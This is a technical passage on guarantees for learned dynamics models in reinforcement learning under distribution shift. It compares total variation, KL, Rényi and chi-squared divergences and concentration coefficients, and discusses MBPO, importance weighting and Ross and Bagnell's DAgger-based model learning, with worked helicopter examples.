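The proof compares J(π) with J^(π) through J(β), the real return of the old policy, so it does not need the model's error under the new policy, which has not been measured. The step from J(π) to J(β) changes only the policy and contributes ε_π. The step from J(β) to J^(π) changes both the policy and the dynamics and contributes ε_m + ε_π, where ε_m is the model's error averaged over β's states. In both steps the error grows as t·ε, as in the previous argument, and summing t·ε with discounting gives the squared effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ)².

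(The appendix words its lemma on this growth in terms of KL, but the proof uses total variation. Read with KL it is false. The fair coin and the 60 per cent coin are 0.020 nats apart, and their total variation is 0.1 after a single toss.)

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and both errors at 0.001, the guarantee subtracts 59.8 from a return that cannot exceed 100. The policy change accounts for 40 of the 59.8. The other 19.8 is twice what the simulation lemma gives, because the proof uses the L1 distance when half of it would suffice for non-negative rewards. For the two autopilots, with ε_π = 0.08, the guarantee subtracts more than 3,000.

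Janner and colleagues then shorten the simulations. In a branched rollout, the real system under β supplies a starting state, and the model simulates only k steps of π from there. Writing J_k for the return under this scheme and combining two of their terms, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≥ J_k − 2·r_max·[γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (2ε_π + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π))/(1 − γ)]

Longer rollouts shrink the term with γ^k, because less of the return then depends on the states the old policy visited, but they also give the model and the policies more steps to diverge. The second effect is always larger, so the bound is tightest at k = 0. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the γ^k term by at most ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). With both errors at 0.001, the amount subtracted is 20.4 at k = 0 and 24.5 at k = 10.

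Janner and colleagues point out that the bound, taken literally, is best at k = 0, which means never using the model. This holds even for a perfect model (ε_m = 0), because the analysis always adds a shift term, allowing the model's error under π to be as large as ε_m + 2ε_π.

They fix this by putting the model's error under the new policy, ε_m', directly into the bound. The bracket becomes γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m'/(1 − γ), and another simulated step helps as long as γ^k·ε_π exceeds ε_m'. If ε_m' is half of ε_π and γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps. At ε_π = 0.001 the subtracted amount falls only from 20 to 16.9. Training data alone no longer guarantees the bound, because ε_m' is an error under deployment. Janner and colleagues extrapolate it from measurements in which models trained on more data lost less accuracy as the policy changed.

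The resulting algorithm, MBPO, reached in 300,000 steps on a simulated four-legged robot the performance that a leading model-free method reached in 3 million. On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping them at a single step retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them were worse. These results are good evidence for short rollouts but weaker evidence for the theorems, since the schedules differed from task to task and did not come from the formula.

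Later bounds for learned models keep the same terms. *MrCoM* (2025), which studies world models that have to work across several scenarios, adds a state-representation error to the model error and the policy difference, and its bound is linear in all three.

The policy term can scale with ε² if the engineer also knows how much better or worse π's actions are than β's at the states β visits. The trust-region analysis estimates J(π) from these differences. The estimate accounts for the first disagreement between the coupled helicopters, so an error requires a second disagreement. The correction is 4γε²·A/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest gain or loss from a single action. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.04·A. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this analysis inside a learned world model, where it needs an added penalty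 for errors in the learned values. It recommends keeping the planner's policy close to the policy that generated the data.

### Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber

Engineers often measure KL and convert it to total variation, as Janner and colleagues do for their policies. In *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) bound the return lost between a simulator and a real system by a total variation between their occupancies. They note that replacing it with KL requires absolute continuity, so the conversion brings back a condition that total variation does not need.

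Even where KL is finite, Pinsker's inequality is vacuous from 2 nats upwards. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, makes the case for a less familiar inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978:

TV(Q, P) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(Q||P)))

The right-hand side is below 1 for every finite KL. One proof uses the sums of min(P, Q) and max(P, Q) over all points, which are 1 − TV and 1 + TV. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their product, 1 − TV², is at least the square of Σ_x √(P(x)·Q(x)). This last sum is the average of √(P/Q) under Q, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^(−KL(Q||P)/2). Therefore 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL(Q||P)), which rearranges to the bound.

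For two Gaussians of equal spread, the inequalities compare with the exact distance as follows:

| KL in nats | Exact total variation | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.9998 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle-Huber up to a KL of about 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter beyond that. For small KL, Bretagnolle-Huber is looser by a factor of up to √2, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller. Canonne also quotes an older inequality by Vajda that is always tighter than Bretagnolle-Huber and gives a bound of 0.90 at 2 nats, but it has to be solved numerically.

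Bretagnolle-Huber improves a shift bound only slightly, because its bound on total variation is never vacuous but the training error still has to be added. With B = 1 and a training error of 0.01, the sum passes 1 and becomes vacuous at about 3.9 nats. At 2 nats and a training error of 0.001, Bretagnolle-Huber limits the deployment error to 0.93, whereas the two-coin bound gives 0.39 from the same two numbers. Canonne uses the inequality to prove how many samples a test needs to tell two distributions apart with a very small chance of error, which depends on the behaviour at large KL.

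### When to use it

Total variation measures how much probability has moved, regardless of whether it moved to familiar or unfamiliar situations. The controller described earlier visits only half of the situations the expert flew through, in the same proportions, so the average error can at most double, from 0.001 to 0.002. The total variation is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.501. Even the two-coin bound is tighter, at 0.165. Total variation is therefore the wrong measure for a large shift within situations that the training data covers well.

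The total variation bound works well when the shift is small compared with the error an engineer can tolerate. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the distance is 0.01, the training error only has to be below 0.04. It also suits a known change of policy, because the recorded states are enough to bound the distance.

Total variation has its clearest advantage over KL when deployment only rarely leaves the region covered by the training data. Suppose an engineer adds an emergency manoeuvre to an existing autopilot, and the manoeuvre appears in no recording but would trigger at one recorded state in 10,000. KL(Q||P) is then infinite. At γ = 0.99, the total variation between the occupancies is at most 0.01. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model with a training error of 0.001 therefore has a deployment error of at most 0.011, even if its predictions during the manoeuvre are worthless.

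## Rényi and chi-squared divergences

Bounds based on total variation add a shift term to the training error. Bounds based on Rényi divergences, which measure shift through powers of the density ratio, multiply the training error by a shift factor, so the whole bound shrinks as the training error falls.

Write r(x) for the density ratio dQ/dP at a state-action pair x. For any order α above 0 other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

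D_α(Q||P) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_P[r^α]

For orders above 1, it is infinite by convention whenever Q gives probability to a set that P never visits. The limit at order 1 is KL(Q||P), and the limit at order infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1:

χ²(Q||P) = E_P[(r − 1)²] = Σ_x (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x)

Since r averages 1 under P, expanding the square gives χ² = E_P[r²] − 1. At order 2 the Rényi divergence is ln E_P[r²], so

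D_2(Q||P) = ln(1 + χ²(Q||P))

For the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so χ² is 0.04 and D_2 is 0.039. Four earlier examples compare as follows, in nats:

| Shift from P to Q | Order ½ | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin to 60 per cent coin | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.18 |
| Time in one region rises from 0.1 to 20 per cent | 0.19 | 0.88 | 3.70 | 5.30 |
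| New controller visits only half of the expert's situations | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| New controller spends 1 per cent of its time outside the data | 0.010 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

No row falls from left to right. To see why, use one factor of r to turn the average under P into an average under Q, so that E_P[r^α] = E_Q[r^(α−1)]. Then

exp(D_α(Q||P)) = (E_Q[r^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1))

The right-hand side is a power mean of the density ratio over the situations met in deployment. At order 2 it is the ordinary average, which is 40.6 in the region example, and at order 1 it is the geometric mean. A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. For 1 < α < β, the function t^((α−1)/(β−1)) is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

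E_Q[r^(α−1)] ≤ (E_Q[r^(β−1)])^((α−1)/(β−1))

and taking the power 1/(α − 1) of both sides gives D_α ≤ D_β. van Erven and Harremoës prove the same for all orders from 0 to infinity. They also show that, as long as the values are finite, the divergence is constant in α only when Q is P restricted to some event, as in the third row.

For small shifts, Rényi divergences of different orders give nearly the same information. George, Zheng and Bansal (2024), in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory*, recall that every smooth divergence built from the density ratio approaches a fixed multiple of χ² as the two distributions approach each other. For KL the multiple is one half, and the coin example is already close to this, with a KL of 0.020 and a χ² of 0.04.

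### A bound that multiplies the training error

Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by a product of averages. Applied to the exact change of measure, E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[r·ℓ], it gives for any α above 1

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (E_P[r^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[ℓ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

By the definition of D_α, the first factor is exp(((α−1)/α)·D_α(Q||P)). *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the same result using base-2 logarithms. The second factor is the α/(α−1) norm of the loss under P, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large losses.

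Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove this bound and simplify it for a loss between 0 and B. Such a loss satisfies ℓ^(α/(α−1)) ≤ B^(1/(α−1))·ℓ, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ B^(1/α) · (exp(D_α(Q||P)) · E_P[ℓ])^((α−1)/α)

At order 2, Hölder's inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the bound becomes √(B·(1 + χ²)·E_P[ℓ]). At order infinity, the bound is the largest density ratio times E_P[ℓ]. In the region example, with a training error of 0.001 and B = 1, the order-2 bound is 0.202 and the order-infinity bound is 0.2, which equals the true deployment error.

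If the divergence is finite, the Hölder bound goes to zero with the training error. The square-root KL bound does not, and the two-coin bound does so only logarithmically. Lower orders allow more extreme density ratios, but the Hölder bound then shrinks more slowly as the fit improves. Cutting the training error tenfold divides the bound by 10 at order infinity, by 3.2 at order 2 and by only 1.2 at order 1.1. As the order α approaches 1 with the divergence finite, the bound approaches B, so the limit is not a useful KL bound.

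For a binary loss and a sufficiently large divergence budget, Mansour and colleagues also construct a deployment distribution that stays within the budget and has an error close to the bound. At order 2, the constructed error is √(χ²·E_P[ℓ]) and the bound is √((1 + χ²)·E_P[ℓ]), where χ² is the largest value the budget allows.

The two differ most when the shift is small. If nothing has shifted, the order-2 bound turns a training error of 0.001 into 0.032. Subtracting averages before applying Cauchy-Schwarz repairs this. Because r − 1 averages zero under P,

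E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E_P[(r − 1)·(ℓ − E_P[ℓ])] ≤ √(χ²(Q||P) · Var_P(ℓ))

where Var_P(ℓ) is the variance of the loss in training. For a yes-or-no loss the variance is E_P[ℓ]·(1 − E_P[ℓ]), which gives the chi-squared inequality that Liu and colleagues derive from data processing. With the shift between the two coins and a training error of 0.001, the result is 0.0073 instead of 0.032. In the region example it is exactly 0.2. A loss of 0.1 everywhere has zero variance, so the bound stays at 0.1 under any shift with a finite χ², where the two-coin bound allowed 0.257. Engineers can estimate the variance from held-out recordings, which makes this the most convenient form of the order-2 bound.

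The Hölder bound also works for unbounded losses, provided the α/(α−1) norm of the loss is finite. For the earlier model, whose position error under P is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the squared error averages 1 cm² and the fourth power of the error averages 3 cm⁴. Suppose the shift has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and an order-2 Rényi divergence of 1 nat, as between two Gaussians of equal variance. The order-2 bound is then √(3e), or 2.86 cm², compared with 3.41 cm² from the KL bound.

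Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use the same inequality outside distribution shift. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, they bound averages over a neural network's weights during noisy training by averages over its weights at initialisation. They contribute an upper bound on the Rényi divergence between the two weight distributions that holds throughout training.

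### Two Gaussian shifts

Suppose the expert's altitude is Gaussian around the hover point with a standard deviation of one metre, and the new controller hovers m metres higher with the same spread. At height x the density ratio is exp(mx − m²/2). The average of its α-th power under P is exp(α(α − 1)m²/2), so

D_α(Q||P) = α·m²/2

The KL divergence is m²/2, and the order-2 Rényi divergence is twice that. The density ratio keeps growing with height, so it has no upper limit for any nonzero m, even a millimetre. The order-infinity bound therefore fails even for a shift so small that every other measure is close to 0.

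Every finite order gives a valid bound, so an engineer may pick the best one. For B = 1, write L for the logarithm of the inverse training error and κ for the KL divergence. If L exceeds κ, the best order is √(L/κ), and the Hölder bound becomes

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ exp(−(√L − √κ)²)

For κ = 0.1 nats, which corresponds to hovering about 45 centimetres higher, the results are:

| Training error | Two-coin bound from KL | Best order α | Hölder bound | Largest error possible |
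|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 4.8 | 0.236 | 0.202 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.8 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 0.038 | 8.3 | 0.0048 | 0.0041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 9.6 | 0.00062 | 0.00053 |

The last column comes from the worst model with the given training error, which is always wrong above some altitude and perfect below it. At a training error of 0.001, the Hölder bound is within a fifth of this worst case, while the two-coin bound is nine times too large. KL is an average of ln r, so its value doesn't rule out an extreme density ratio r somewhere. A finite divergence of order 8 rules out most such extremes. An engineer who knew both distributions exactly could compute the last column directly, without either bound.

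Now suppose the two controllers hover at the same height, but the variance of the altitude is 1 in training and 2 in deployment. The KL divergence is ½(2 − 1 − ln 2), or only about 0.153 nats. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the integral of Q(x)²/P(x). Both Q(x)² and P(x) are proportional to e^(−x²/2), so their quotient is constant, and the integral and the divergence are both infinite.

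The formula that van Erven and Harremoës give for Gaussians shows where the divergence becomes infinite. For orders above 1, it is finite only if α·σ_P² exceeds (α − 1)·σ_Q², where σ_P² and σ_Q² are the training and deployment variances. In this example that means orders below 2. At order 2 in general, the deployment variance must be less than twice the training variance. (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, state this condition with standard deviations in place of variances, which is too lenient.)

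Rényi orders between 1 and 2 still give a Hölder bound here, but a weaker one. At a training error of 0.001, the best order is about 1.9 and gives 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.051 from the two-coin bound. At 0.0001, the Hölder bound is 0.020 and the two-coin bound is 0.032. The Hölder bound is therefore tighter than the two-coin bound only once the model fits well.

Even that option can be unavailable when the deployment distribution has heavier tails. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a deployment density e^(−2|x|) with a standard normal training distribution, where KL is about 0.17 nats but the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite. The two-coin bound still works in this case, but the Hölder bound gives no guarantee.

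### Orders above 1 do not repair an infinite KL

If the KL divergence is infinite, the chi-squared divergence and every Rényi divergence D_α with α above 1 are infinite too, because D_α is at least as large as KL. These divergences can also be infinite when KL is finite, as the Gaussian with doubled variance shows. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the KL and Rényi versions of guarantees for learning algorithms likewise become vacuous together.

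A Rényi divergence estimated from recorded data can be finite when the true divergence is infinite. Suppose the training coin always lands heads and the deployment coin is fair. The density ratio r is ½ on every recorded toss, so the average of r² over the recordings is ¼. The logarithm of this average is −1.39, but the true order-2 divergence is infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës use these two coins to explain why the formula needs the convention for sets that have zero probability under P. The error is detectable here because the estimate is negative, which a Rényi divergence cannot be, and because the average of r is ½ when it should be 1.

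Orders below 1 do stay finite under partial overlap. They are infinite only when Q and P do not overlap at all. If the new controller spends 1 per cent of its time outside the data and otherwise matches the expert, then for α below 1

D_α(Q||P) = (α/(1 − α)) · ln(1/0.99)

This is 0.010 at α = ½, 0.09 at α = 0.9 and about 1 at α = 0.99, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

The data-processing argument also works at order ½, where the Rényi divergence is a function of the squared Hellinger distance. If the training error is zero, the deployment error is at most 1 − exp(−D_½), which is 0.01 in this example. If the training error is 0.001, the bound is 0.017, somewhat worse than the 0.011 from total variation. As with total variation, no bound based on an order below 1 can vanish with the training error, so the product form is lost.

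*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) keeps the product by using the split between covered and uncovered situations described earlier and applying Hölder's inequality to the covered part. Its theorem concerns weighted votes of classifiers, but the split also works for a bounded loss on a dynamics model. The average of r^α can then be taken over the recorded region alone, because a separate term accounts for the uncovered part.

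Their theorem also uses the fact that, for yes-or-no labels, the average error of a randomly drawn classifier equals half the rate at which two such classifiers disagree, plus the rate at which both are wrong. Disagreement can be measured on deployment inputs without labels, and the divergence multiplies only the rate at which both are wrong. For dynamics models, one could measure disagreement with an ensemble, but the identity requires that there be only two possible answers.

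### Importance weighting and the effective sample size

Importance weighting uses the density ratio r to estimate the model's deployment error from recorded data. It multiplies the loss at each recorded pair by r, so pairs that are more common in deployment than in the recorded data count for more. The weighted average (1/n)·Σ r(x_i)·ℓ(x_i) over n recorded pairs has expectation E_Q[ℓ] if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The Hölder bound gives only an upper limit on this error. However, importance weighting requires the value of r at every recorded pair.

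Its reliability depends on how much the weights vary. They average 1 under P, and their variance is E_P[r²] − 1, so

Var_P(r) = χ²(Q||P) = exp(D_2(Q||P)) − 1

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that the α-th moment of the weights is exp((α − 1)·D_α). Metelli and colleagues omit the factor α − 1, which equals 1 at order 2, the case they use.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of pairs drawn from deployment that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals n/(1 + χ²), or n·exp(−D_2). For a hover 45 centimetres higher, a million recorded pairs still count as about 819,000, but in the region example they count as only 24,600.

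Metelli and colleagues turn this into a guarantee using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided bound that needs only the variance. Applied to a loss between 0 and B, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (1/n)·Σ r(x_i)·ℓ(x_i) + B·√((1 − δ)·exp(D_2(Q||P))/(δ·n))

In the region example, with a million independent pairs, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.028. The bound uses a variance-based inequality because Hoeffding's requires bounded weights, and under Gaussian shifts the weights are often unbounded.

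*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, shows what happens when the Rényi divergence of order 2 is infinite. This occurs, for example, when both distributions are Gaussian with mean zero and the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in deployment. The most extreme of n training points then lies about √(2·ln n) from zero and has an importance weight of order n^0.99, so a few points dominate the weighted average.

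They also trained classifiers with importance weights on mixtures of Gaussians. The variance of the weights is finite only when the training spread is more than 0.71 times the deployment spread. Learning succeeded fairly quickly at 0.75 times, but at 0.3 times the test error was still near 50 per cent after 5,000 examples. These results are consistent with the predicted threshold, though two ratios are too few to locate it.

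Order 2 is also central to their theory. If the second moment of the weights is finite, the gap between weighted training error and deployment error for a model class of limited complexity shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8), even if the weights are unbounded. When the weights are bounded, the rate is the usual n^(−1/2). They also prove a lower bound. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, then for large enough n there is a small but fixed probability that the weighted error of some model in the class is off by at least √(χ²/(4n)).

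Weighting whole flights fails much sooner than weighting single pairs. The two autopilots with noise 0.1 and an offset of 0.02 have an order-2 divergence of 0.04 nats per step. The noise is independent from step to step and the offset is constant, so the divergence over a 400-step flight is 16 nats. Nearly nine million recorded flights then have an effective sample size of one. The weights for pooled state-action pairs vary less, but they depend on how often each policy visits each state, so the engineer has to estimate them.

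According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026), importance weighting performs poorly unless the density ratio is estimated very accurately. The paper analyses a method that adds a preliminary prediction model. The leading error term is then the product of the two estimation errors, so one good estimate can compensate for a poor one. The method needs inputs from deployment but not their outcomes. Having inputs without outcomes is common in medicine, where diagnoses are expensive, but rare for dynamics models, because a flight that records the states and actions met in deployment also records the next states.

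## Concentration coefficients

The bluntest summary of the density ratio is its largest value,

C = sup_x Q(x)/P(x)

where x runs over state-action pairs. Researchers call C the concentration coefficient or the concentrability coefficient, and it is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order infinity. For any loss that is never negative,

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(dQ/dP) · ℓ] ≤ C · E_P[ℓ]

because replacing the ratio by its largest value can only raise the average. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, survey how agents can learn from fixed recordings, and many of the guarantees they present go through this inequality.

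For the fair coin and the 60 per cent coin, C is 1.2, so a training error of 0.001 becomes at most 0.0012 in deployment, whereas the two-coin bound allows up to 0.0125. In the region example, C is 200 and the bound is exact. Given only C and the training error, no tighter bound exists, because all of the model's errors may lie in a region visited C times as often in deployment as in training.

The inequality holds without an upper bound B on the loss, so the loss can be the KL prediction error. If KL(T*||T^) averages 0.02 under P and C is 2, its average under Q is at most 0.04. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation between T* and T^ is then at most 0.14 in deployment, compared with at most 0.1 in training.

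### From the largest error to the average error

The concentration coefficient came from the analysis of dynamic programming, a family of algorithms that find good policies by repeatedly updating estimates of the return from each state. One of these algorithms, value iteration, estimates the best achievable return. In a large system, engineers approximate each update by regression. Under the classical guarantee for value iteration, if no update is wrong by more than ε in any state, the resulting policy ends up within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best return, which is 19,800·ε for γ = 0.99. Munos (2007) points out in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* that regression controls the average error over the training distribution, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest error in any state. In a system with N states, the largest error can be N times the average.

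Munos replaced the factor N with a coefficient C that depends on where policies can take the system. If no state is more than C times as likely in use as in the training distribution, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C, and the root-mean-square error by at most √C. For example, if C is 2, a model with a root-mean-square position error of 1 cm in training has an error of at most 1.41 cm in use.

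The definition of the coefficient has changed over time. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) traces the earliest version to *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003), which analyses an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. This coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of any single transition, T*(s' | s, a), and the training probability of s'. It is small when the dynamics are so random that every state leads almost anywhere. Under deterministic dynamics it can be as large as the number of states, as Munos shows with a walk along a chain of N states and uniform training data. His later coefficient compares the training distribution with the distribution of states that any sequence of policies reaches after m steps, averaged over m with discounted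 weights. In the same chain, this coefficient can stay small however large N is.

Comparing one step at a time can still overstate the shift. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a long deterministic chain of states with only one possible action, where the training data exactly match the pooled occupancy of the only policy. There is no shift, so C is 1. But the system is in its first state with certainty at the first step, while that state makes up only a share 1 − γ of the pooled data. The ratio for that step is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. It is larger for every later step, so a coefficient built from separate steps is at least 100.

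### The squared average

Xie and Jiang also replace the largest ratio with the average of its square,

C_sq = E_P[(dQ/dP)²]

which is 1 + χ²(Q||P). It never exceeds C, because one of the two factors of dQ/dP is at most C and the other averages 1 under P. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, had used the squared ratio ten years earlier. In the region example C_sq is 40.6 and C is 200.

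As in the order-2 Rényi bound, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality pairs it with the average squared loss:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ √(C_sq · E_P[ℓ²])

The maximum likelihood guarantee suits this inequality because it already controls the average of a square. With N candidate models that include T*, and n independent transitions, it keeps E_P[D_H²(T*, T^)] below 2·ln(N/δ)/n. Since total variation is at most D_H,

E_Q[TV(T*, T^)] ≤ √(C_sq · E_P[D_H²(T*, T^)]) ≤ √(2·C_sq·ln(N/δ)/n)

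The same bound holds with C in place of C_sq, so using the smaller coefficient here involves no trade-off. By the simulation lemma, the error in the predicted return is then at most γ·r_max/(1 − γ)² times the right-hand side.

The shift has the same effect as dividing the number of recorded transitions by the coefficient. With a million candidates and γ = 0.99, about 33 million transitions guarantee an error of at most 10 out of 100 when there is no shift. In the region example, the same guarantee takes 1.3 billion transitions with C_sq, or 6.6 billion with C. More data can therefore offset the shift, which is impossible when the shift term is added to the training error, as with total variation.

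The largest ratio remains useful for the chain rule over whole trajectories, which needs the average of D_H² under Q, not just the average of D_H. For 100 undiscounted steps and the average squared Hellinger error of 0.000034 from a million transitions, the chain rule bounded the return error by 15 out of 100 without shift. The bound rises to 22 when C = 2 and becomes vacuous when C exceeds about 42.

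### Two coefficients in one guarantee

So far the deployed policy has been given in advance. An engineer usually gets it by optimising against the model, and then the density ratio depends on what the optimiser finds. Write C(π) for the largest ratio between the occupancy of a policy π and the training distribution P. Let π^ be the policy that the optimiser returns and π' any policy to compare it with, such as the expert's. Ross and Bagnell prove a theorem that, rewritten for returns and total variation, reads

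J(π^) ≥ J(π') − ε_opt − (C(π^) + C(π')) · (γ·r_max/(1 − γ)²) · E_P[TV(T*, T^)]

where ε_opt is the amount by which π' beats π^ inside the model, at most zero if the optimiser is perfect.

The proof splits the real difference J(π') − J(π^) into three parts: the model's underestimate of J(π'), the optimiser's failure to find a better policy, and the model's overestimate of J(π^). The simulation lemma bounds the first and third parts in terms of the model error averaged over the occupancy of π' and π^ respectively. The change of measure then bounds these averages by C(π') and C(π^) times the training error. Ross and Bagnell construct examples in which the theorem holds with equality.

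It is reasonable for the bound to depend on C(π'), since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. C(π^) is more of a problem because it is unknown until the optimiser has run, and the optimiser tends to favour policies that exploit the model's errors. A guarantee given in advance must therefore use the largest C(π) over all the policies the optimiser could return.

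The safest training distribution for that purpose is uniform over all state-action pairs, but the coefficient can then be as large as the number of pairs. A helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, each divided into ten cells, has 10^25 pairs. If the training data instead come from flying a base policy, C(π^) can be infinite, and π^ can be arbitrarily worse than the base policy.

Suppose the expert generates the data and is also the comparison policy, so that C(π') = 1. The model's average total variation error is 0.0001, and the optimiser returns the controller that visits the expert's rare region 200 times as often, which gives C(π^) = 200. For γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the maximum return is 100 and the subtracted term is 201 · 9,900 · 0.0001, or about 199, of which C(π^) contributes 198.

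### Half the data from the current policy

Ross and Bagnell remove C(π^) by collecting data in rounds, adapting DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for imitation learning. In round i the engineer optimises a policy π_i against the current model, then collects new transitions. Each transition comes with probability one half from a fixed exploration distribution ν, such as the expert's flights, and otherwise from the occupancy of π_i, which the engineer samples by flying π_i in the real system. The engineer adds these transitions to all the earlier ones and refits the model.

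Let e_ν be the error of the model in round i averaged over ν, and e_π its error averaged over the occupancy of π_i. The error on that round's mixed data is ½e_ν + ½e_π. Let C(π') now be the largest ratio between the occupancy of π' and ν. The two model errors in the proof add up to at most

e_π + C(π')·e_ν ≤ C(π')·(e_π + e_ν) = 2·C(π')·(error on the mixed data)

The first step uses C(π') ≥ 1, which holds for any maximum density ratio. No coefficient for π_i remains, because the data include flights flown by π_i. In the example above, an average error of 0.0001 on the mixed data would put the learned policy within 2 points of the expert.

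The model of round i produces π_i, so it cannot have been fitted to the flights of π_i. Ross and Bagnell therefore treat the rounds as an online learning problem, in which the learner chooses a model before receiving the data used to judge it. The average loss of a no-regret method approaches that of the best single model in hindsight as the number of rounds grows. For many model classes, refitting to all the data so far has this property. The gap typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and the remaining term is the error of the best model in the class on the pooled data, multiplied by 2·C(π').

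The guarantee covers the best policy found in any round, or a policy drawn at random from all the rounds for each flight. At least one of the policies is good unless no model in the class fits the pooled data well, and the engineer can check the fit. Training on a single batch of data gives no such guarantee, because a model can fit the batch closely and still produce a bad controller.

The equal split matters when the model class is misspecified. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng flew the expert only in the first round and the learned policies afterwards, so the expert's share of the data shrank with each round. If the model class cannot fit all the data, the learned model will then lose accuracy on the expert's flights, which are the evidence that a better way of flying exists.

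### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell compared the method with a single-batch procedure on their simulated helicopter, averaging every result over 20 random seeds. For hovering, each method received 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds (5,000 transitions) when the controls acted at once and 100 rounds (10,000) when they took effect one step late. For the nose-in funnel, which consisted of four complete rotations at a radius of 5, each method received 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds (50,000).

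They tried three exploration distributions: the expert's flights, the expert's flights with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the controls, and points scattered around the desired path with standard deviation 0.05 in the state and 0.01 in the controls. DAgger beat the batch method on all three tasks with every distribution. In each hovering task, DAgger did well with all three distributions, while the batch method did well with only one. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off. A method that learned a controller without a model barely improved with 100 transitions per round. Even with 500, its average total cost was still about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

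In hovering, DAgger eventually beat the expert as well. Ross and Bagnell had computed the expert by linearising the true physics around the hover point. Strong gusts and the delay push the helicopter far from that point, where a linear model fitted to the states it actually visits works better.

These results support collecting data from the learned policy, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The controllers apply a single control setting in each state, so the largest density ratio is infinite for nearly every comparison. The exception is the expert compared with its own noise-free flights, where C(π') is 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the runs with the two noisy exploration distributions, which also performed well.

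### Whole trajectories and single pairs

C can be much larger when computed over whole trajectories than over state-action pairs. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions. The recordings come from a policy that picks each action with probability one half, and the policy in use always picks the first. It therefore always produces the same sequence of H actions, which the random policy produces with probability 2^(−H), so the largest ratio over whole trajectories is 2^H. The largest ratio over state-action pairs is only 2, because half of the recorded pairs contain the first action.

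For 20 steps the trajectory ratio is about a million, and for a 400-step flight it is about 10^120. Estimators that reweight whole trajectories have an error of order √(A^H/n) times the largest possible return, where A is the largest action ratio per step, H is the horizon and n is the number of recordings. The number of recordings needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon unless A is within about 1/H of 1, which keeps the new policy very close to the old one. A dynamics model avoids this problem because it predicts from the current state and action alone. In the example, a model with a training error of 0.001 has a deployment error of at most 0.002 for any H.

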